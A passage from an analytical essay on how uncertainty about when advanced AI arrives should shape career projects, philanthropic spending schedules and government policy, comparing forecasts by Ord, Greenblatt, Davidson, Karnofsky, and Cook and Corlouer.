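Ord's ten-year figure assumes that his yearly chance stays constant between 2031 and 2038. Greenblatt's assumes that the 15% yearly chance implied by the second half of his forecast continues.

For a five-year project, the choice among the simple priors hardly matters, because few people know the value of their options well enough to tell an advantage of 1.01 from one of 1.10. Ord does not consider even a 20% loss large, and he says it is not unusual for a person's best option to be several times as good as the second best. If the ratio between the two is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 5, a 20% loss reverses 14% of choices (ln 1.25 / ln 5), a 43% loss reverses 35%, and the log-uniform prior's 9% loss reverses 6%.

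Ord's own guess is more cautious. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, Ord thinks it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He also considers that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Toby Ord supports the case for long projects with his own history. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to charity. He almost didn't write his book *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close. These examples show how much long projects can achieve, but they are weak evidence about the risk, because anyone who looks back on a finished project does so in a world where AGI did not come first.

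The result also depends on which milestone would make the project worthless. A commenter objected that Ord's threshold, AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science, is too vague for people to tell when it has been reached. Ord answered that with a precise test, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, people would still have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for their work. That seems right for planning, although the vague threshold makes the 20% harder to check.

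### Work aimed at an early arrival

Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He argued that early arrival is riskier, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI takes longer, more so than work designed for a late arrival would be if AI came early.

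Leverage is the good that a given effort does if the milestone arrives at a particular time. Suppose one kind of work helps only if the milestone arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. If p is the chance of arrival within five years, the first kind is better when its leverage is more than (1 − p)/p times that of the second.

A community can also split its effort. If each doubling of effort on either kind adds the same benefit, and early work has L times the leverage, the best share for early work is pL/(pL + 1 − p). The last column assumes L = 4.

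| Forecast | Leverage at which early work breaks even | Share of effort for early work |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 74 | 5% |
| Uniform, ending in 2106 | 15 | 21% |
| Log-uniform, ending in 2106 | 10 | 28% |
| Ord | 4 | 50% |
| Greenblatt | 1 | 80% |

These answers vary greatly even among the simple priors, unlike the value of the five-year project. Someone who accepts all of Greenblatt's reasons could still reject his conclusion because they assume a lower hazard rate.

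In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord granted that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. He disagreed that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two, and proposed that people specialise in different horizons. The formula supports this proposal for a community with a mixed forecast, because effort on any one horizon has diminishing returns.

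Another reader doubted that short-timeline work does little harm if the milestone comes late, citing AI companies that justify racing to the frontier by saying that AGI is coming soon anyway. If such reasoning speeds up development, acting on the assumption of a high hazard rate raises the actual rate.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out something the debate had mostly missed, that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. Two members of the research group estimated how valuable that future would be if AI research became fully automatic in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both put the value highest for 2035, about 30% higher than for 2027 in one estimate and 50% higher in the other. They saw the main drawback of 2027 as a greater risk that a few people would seize power, and that of 2045 as the greater influence of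 authoritarian governments. They warn that they might rank the dates differently on another day.

The note deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, so the comparison still needs a hazard rate. Under the uniform prior, arrival in 2028–2035 is eight times as likely as arrival in 2027. To justify focusing on 2027, someone would therefore have to reduce takeover risk 10 to 12 times as much as they could by focusing on the later period (8 × 1.29 and 8 × 1.54). If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's November range, they would have to reduce it at most 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

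Forethought also distinguishes between researchers and funders. Experienced researchers can start work at once, so they may have the most leverage if AI comes within a few years. Funders have more leverage if it comes nearer 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a few years. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more.

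### Karnofsky's ten per cent

The choice of prior matters more when a decision depends on a threshold, because a small change in probability can reverse the decision. Open Philanthropy planned to make AI risk a major priority partly because Karnofsky believed there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, May 2016). He called this view moderately robust and was highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

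Davidson later estimated the probability of AGI by 2036, partly to allow comparison with this figure. The table applies the priors to the 20 years after 2016 and the 20 years after 2026. The last column shows what it takes for each prior to give a 10% probability in the first period.

| Prior | 2017–2036 | 2027–2046 | Reaches 10% for 2017–2036 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 5.3% | 5.1% | the first-trial probability is at least 1/121 |
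| Exponential, median 75 years | 16.9% | 16.9% | the median is at most 132 years |
| Uniform, ending in 2106 | 22.2% | 25.0% | the end date is 2216 or earlier |
| Laplace's rule, from 1956 | 24.7% | 22.0% | the count starts in 1837 or later |
| Log-uniform, ending in 2106 | 31.4% | 33.0% | the end date is about 3020 or earlier |

Only Davidson's central calendar-year prior falls short of the threshold of 10% within twenty years. Of the first-trial probabilities he favours, 1/1,000 to 1/100, only those near the top of that range reach it. His mixture of calendar years, research effort and computing power comes much closer, giving 8% for the sixteen years from the end of 2020. At the same average rate, it would give about 10% over twenty years.

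The 1% figure is far safer. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gives a 1.9% chance for 2017–2036, and that chance falls below 1% only if the first-trial probability is under 1/1,921. Karnofsky's two levels of confidence therefore match the priors quite well. The comparison is rough because his transformative AI included systems that lack many human abilities, so it should arrive no later than Davidson's AGI and perhaps much earlier.

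Karnofsky based his 10% mainly on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems remained unsolved, rather than on a prior. Their views implied a chance of at least 10%. A 2014 survey of leading researchers also pointed to a 10% chance of human-level AI within the 20 years, but he gave it less weight because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff.

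The 10% threshold was not strict either. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that the cause would remain a focus area, but with a lower priority, even if the chance within 20 years were negligible. He was mainly allocating senior staff time that year. The benefit of such work is roughly proportional to the chance of arrival, so a forecaster who moves from 10% to 5% should halve the estimated benefit. That changes the decision only if the next-best cause is more than half as good as AI work would be at 10%. Karnofsky thought the stakes were so high that they more than made up for a 10% chance, so the prior affected how much attention AI received more than whether it received any.

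### Spending now or investing

A funder with a fixed sum faces a similar question every year. Money invested today grows, but the milestone may arrive before anyone spends it. Suppose that money left over then is useless. Let r be the growth rate of investments, h a constant hazard rate and d the rate at which other events, such as a war or pandemic, make the work pointless. After t years, a dollar has grown to e^(rt) dollars, and the chance that it can still do any good is e^(−(h + d)t). Its expected value is

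e^((r − d − h)t)

If the hazard rate h is below r − d, where r is the investment return, the expected value of investing grows with time and the funder should invest. If h is above r − d, the funder should spend everything now. With r at 8.5% and d at 2%, the break-even hazard rate is 6.5%. Investing is therefore better under all the simple priors, which put the hazard rate at 0.3% to 1.9% a year, while spending now is better at a yearly chance of 15%.

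A changing hazard rate can overturn this. Take the earlier example of a 15% yearly chance that falls to 3% after 2030. A dollar held until the end of 2030 is worth 0.68 of a dollar spent now (e^0.26 × 0.522). After that, its expected value grows by about 3.5% a year and passes that of a dollar spent now around 2042. A funder who foresees the drop therefore has a reason to hold on, even though the current rate alone would lead them to spend everything. Under the uniform prior, the rate rises instead, and the funder should stop investing and spend everything when it passes 6.5% in 2091.

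Donors may also still benefit from money left over when AGI arrives, as the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes. If a leftover dollar is worth half as much as one spent on safety beforehand, only half the hazard rate counts as a discount, and the break-even rate doubles to 13%.

These all-or-nothing answers come from assuming that the last dollar does as much good as the first. Suppose instead that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit. The benefit of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the amount already spent that year. The best plan makes an extra dollar equally useful in every year, which means

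spending in year t = spending now × e^((r − d)t) × S(t)

To pay for year t, the funder must set aside e^(−rt) times that amount today, so r cancels. Adding up all the years and setting the total equal to the fund gives

share of the fund to spend per year now = 1 / ∫ e^(−dt) S(t) dt

With a constant hazard rate h and a discount rate d, the integral is 1/(h + d) and the share is h + d. If d is zero, the integral is the mean wait, so a funder who expects to wait 20 years on average spends a twentieth each year. The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule has an infinite mean wait, so a funder using it without some other discount would never spend anything.

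The table uses a d of 2%. The middle column treats today's hazard rate as constant, and the last uses the whole curve.

| Forecast | Today's rate plus 2% | Share from the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Exponential, median 75 years | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Laplace's rule, time-invariant | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Uniform, ending in 2106 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Log-uniform, ending in 2106 | 3.9% | 4.4% |
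| Ord | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| 15% a year throughout | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 15% a year until 2030, then 3% | 18.3% | 8.1% |

A rising rate increases the share to spend, and a falling one reduces it. The last two forecasters agree completely about the next four years, but the one who expects a drop should spend less than half as much as the other. That forecaster sees a 52% chance of getting past 2030, after which the remaining money may have to last for decades. On Ord's peaked curve, the effects of the rise and the later fall happen to cancel today. At the start of 2031, as his rate nears its peak, the rate at that time plus 2% would be almost 9%, but taking the whole curve into account gives only about 5%.

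The formula assumes that work keeps its value until the milestone arrives, which is plausible for basic research, but influence over companies and officials fades. In the extreme case, where spending helps only if the milestone arrives that same year, the funder should spread money in proportion to the chance of arrival in each year instead of the survival probability. A forecaster who expects the hazard rate to drop should then spend 22% a year, slightly more than the 18% for a constant rate. An expected drop therefore calls for slower spending on lasting work and faster spending on work that fades.

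### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives a more detailed model of a single funder with $4 billion for AI risk, who divides spending between research and influence. Research loses about 3% of its value a year. Influence loses half its value in under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The fund grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually, and the model applies a 2% discount for other catastrophes. The chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate.

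They fit a log-normal distribution for the arrival date to two points, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060. The distribution's hazard rate rises and then falls, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The yearly chances in the second column are calculated from the medians.

| Median arrival | Average yearly chance until then | Safety easy | Medium | Hard |
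|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8.3% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 3.8% | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 2.4% | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

These shares are higher than the simple formula would give, probably in large part because influence fades. The paper found that heavy early spending can be justified even with a 2050 median if influence fades fast or its cost rises quickly. The hazard rate matters most when safety is hard. With a late median, the funder saves until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve, but with an early median there is no time to save.

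At medium difficulty, the best schedule raises the discounted probability of success by 39% over a steady 4% a year with a 2030 median, 15% with a 2040 median and 12% with a 2050 median. Getting the pace wrong therefore lowers this probability most when the hazard rate is high.

Cook and Corlouer also varied the other inputs. The best rate of spending is higher with a higher discount rate, a larger fund or slower diminishing returns. It is lower if the fund grows more slowly, but still above the community's actual rate, which they put at 3% a year at most. A warning six months before AGI, if a tenth of the remaining money can be spent on it, raises the value of the best plan by 36% and increases the best rate of spending beforehand.

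When Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. With one change of rate allowed, it was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The 4–6% range is more credible than the 35% in the table because it doesn't depend on one set of guesses. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model also leaves out most safety research that the funder does not pay for, and this omission matters most if AGI comes late.

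Within weeks, it became obvious that the calculation had omitted the risk of losing the money before it was spent. More than half of the $32 billion counted as the wider community's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. This risk has the same effect on the calculation as a higher hazard rate.

In the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought 2% was far too high for the risk of non-AI catastrophes. Lowering it would slow spending. The same reader found it absurd that, in a second version of the model, effort peaks after the most likely date of AGI. This timing can make sense because the hazard rate of a log-normal distribution peaks after its most likely date, and waiting even longer can be worthwhile while the community's resources are growing quickly.

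Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains by correcting its forecast. The funder is unsure whether the median AI timeline is 2027 or 2039. Moving from near-certainty in the 2039 forecast to near-certainty in the 2027 forecast, and changing the spending schedule to match, raises the value of the plan by 35–40%. The opposite correction raises it by about 20%. Shifting the weight on either forecast by less than 10 percentage points adds almost nothing.

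Equal weights on the two forecasts give a median of 2030, and changing the weight on either one from 40% to 60% makes little difference. A funder who already gives weight to both can therefore stop refining the forecast fairly early. If safety is hard, more work on timelines would most help someone who is wrongly sure of an early date.

### Policies and dates

Governments have to choose policies without knowing the hazard rate. Ord expects some ministers to treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

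How long a policy lasts partly determines how much it depends on the milestone's date. If a safety rule costs money every year and prevents a loss only if the milestone arrives that year, it is worth having when its yearly cost, as a share of that loss, is below the hazard rate. If a government pays once for something that lasts, such as a laboratory for testing AI systems, the cost as a share of the loss can be as high as the total chance of arrival, discounted for the wait. The table gives both limits, again with a 2% discount.

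| Forecast | Highest yearly cost of a temporary rule | Highest one-off cost of a lasting investment |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 0.3% of the loss | 11% of the loss |
| Exponential, median 75 years | 0.9% | 32% |
| Laplace's rule, time-invariant | 1.4% | 34% |
| Uniform, ending in 2106 | 1.3% | 50% |
| Log-uniform, ending in 2106 | 1.9% | 55% |
| Ord | 3.5% | 63% |
| 15% a year until 2030, then 3% | 15% | 75% |

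Across the forecasts, the limit for the temporary rule varies more than fiftyfold and the limit for the lasting investment about sevenfold. An investment that costs 5% of the loss is worthwhile under every forecast. A rule that costs 5% of the loss each year is worthwhile only under the last forecast, and only until the hazard rate drops in 2031. These limits are upper bounds, since a laboratory needs upkeep to last and cannot prevent the whole loss.

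*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review of the field, sorts policies in a similar way but without calculations. It lists several measures as useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050: technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, tracking of AI capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI comes soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it comes late.

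The review also sets out the case against preparing only for an early date. Regulation that comes too soon can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. If the possible loss is large enough, the argument that being unprepared is worse than over-preparing can justify almost any precaution. The table has the same weakness, because it states every cost as a share of a loss that nobody has measured.

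For policies that depend on the date, the review recommends watching for evidence instead of choosing a forecast:

- Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it.
- Support for research and training should continue steadily, because stopping and starting wastes years of work.
- Help for workers can follow observed job losses, but the systems that deliver it take years of legislation and administration to build.

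Waiting does not work for the last item. If a benefits system takes five years to set up and mass job losses come with one year's warning, a government that waits for the warning will be four years late. Whether to start now depends on the chance of arrival within about five years, which ranges from 1% to 50% in the first table of this section. But the system would be a lasting investment, so it can be worth building even at the low end if its cost is modest.

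Some private choices also depend on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought considers shares in today's leading AI companies most valuable to a funder if it arrives soon, because a slump or new rivals could make them worth less later. Detailed safety plans that use existing techniques also suit an early arrival. Teaching school pupils about AI risk, supporting candidates for junior political office and building up AI safety research in China take longer to pay off, so they suit a late arrival.

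A government that waits for evidence before acting needs signs it can observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests reconsidering long timelines when AI completes software projects lasting several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research. It also warns against tying automatic responses to such signs, because AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. The automation of AI research is especially hard to observe from outside, as METR's partly redacted assessment of Anthropic shows.
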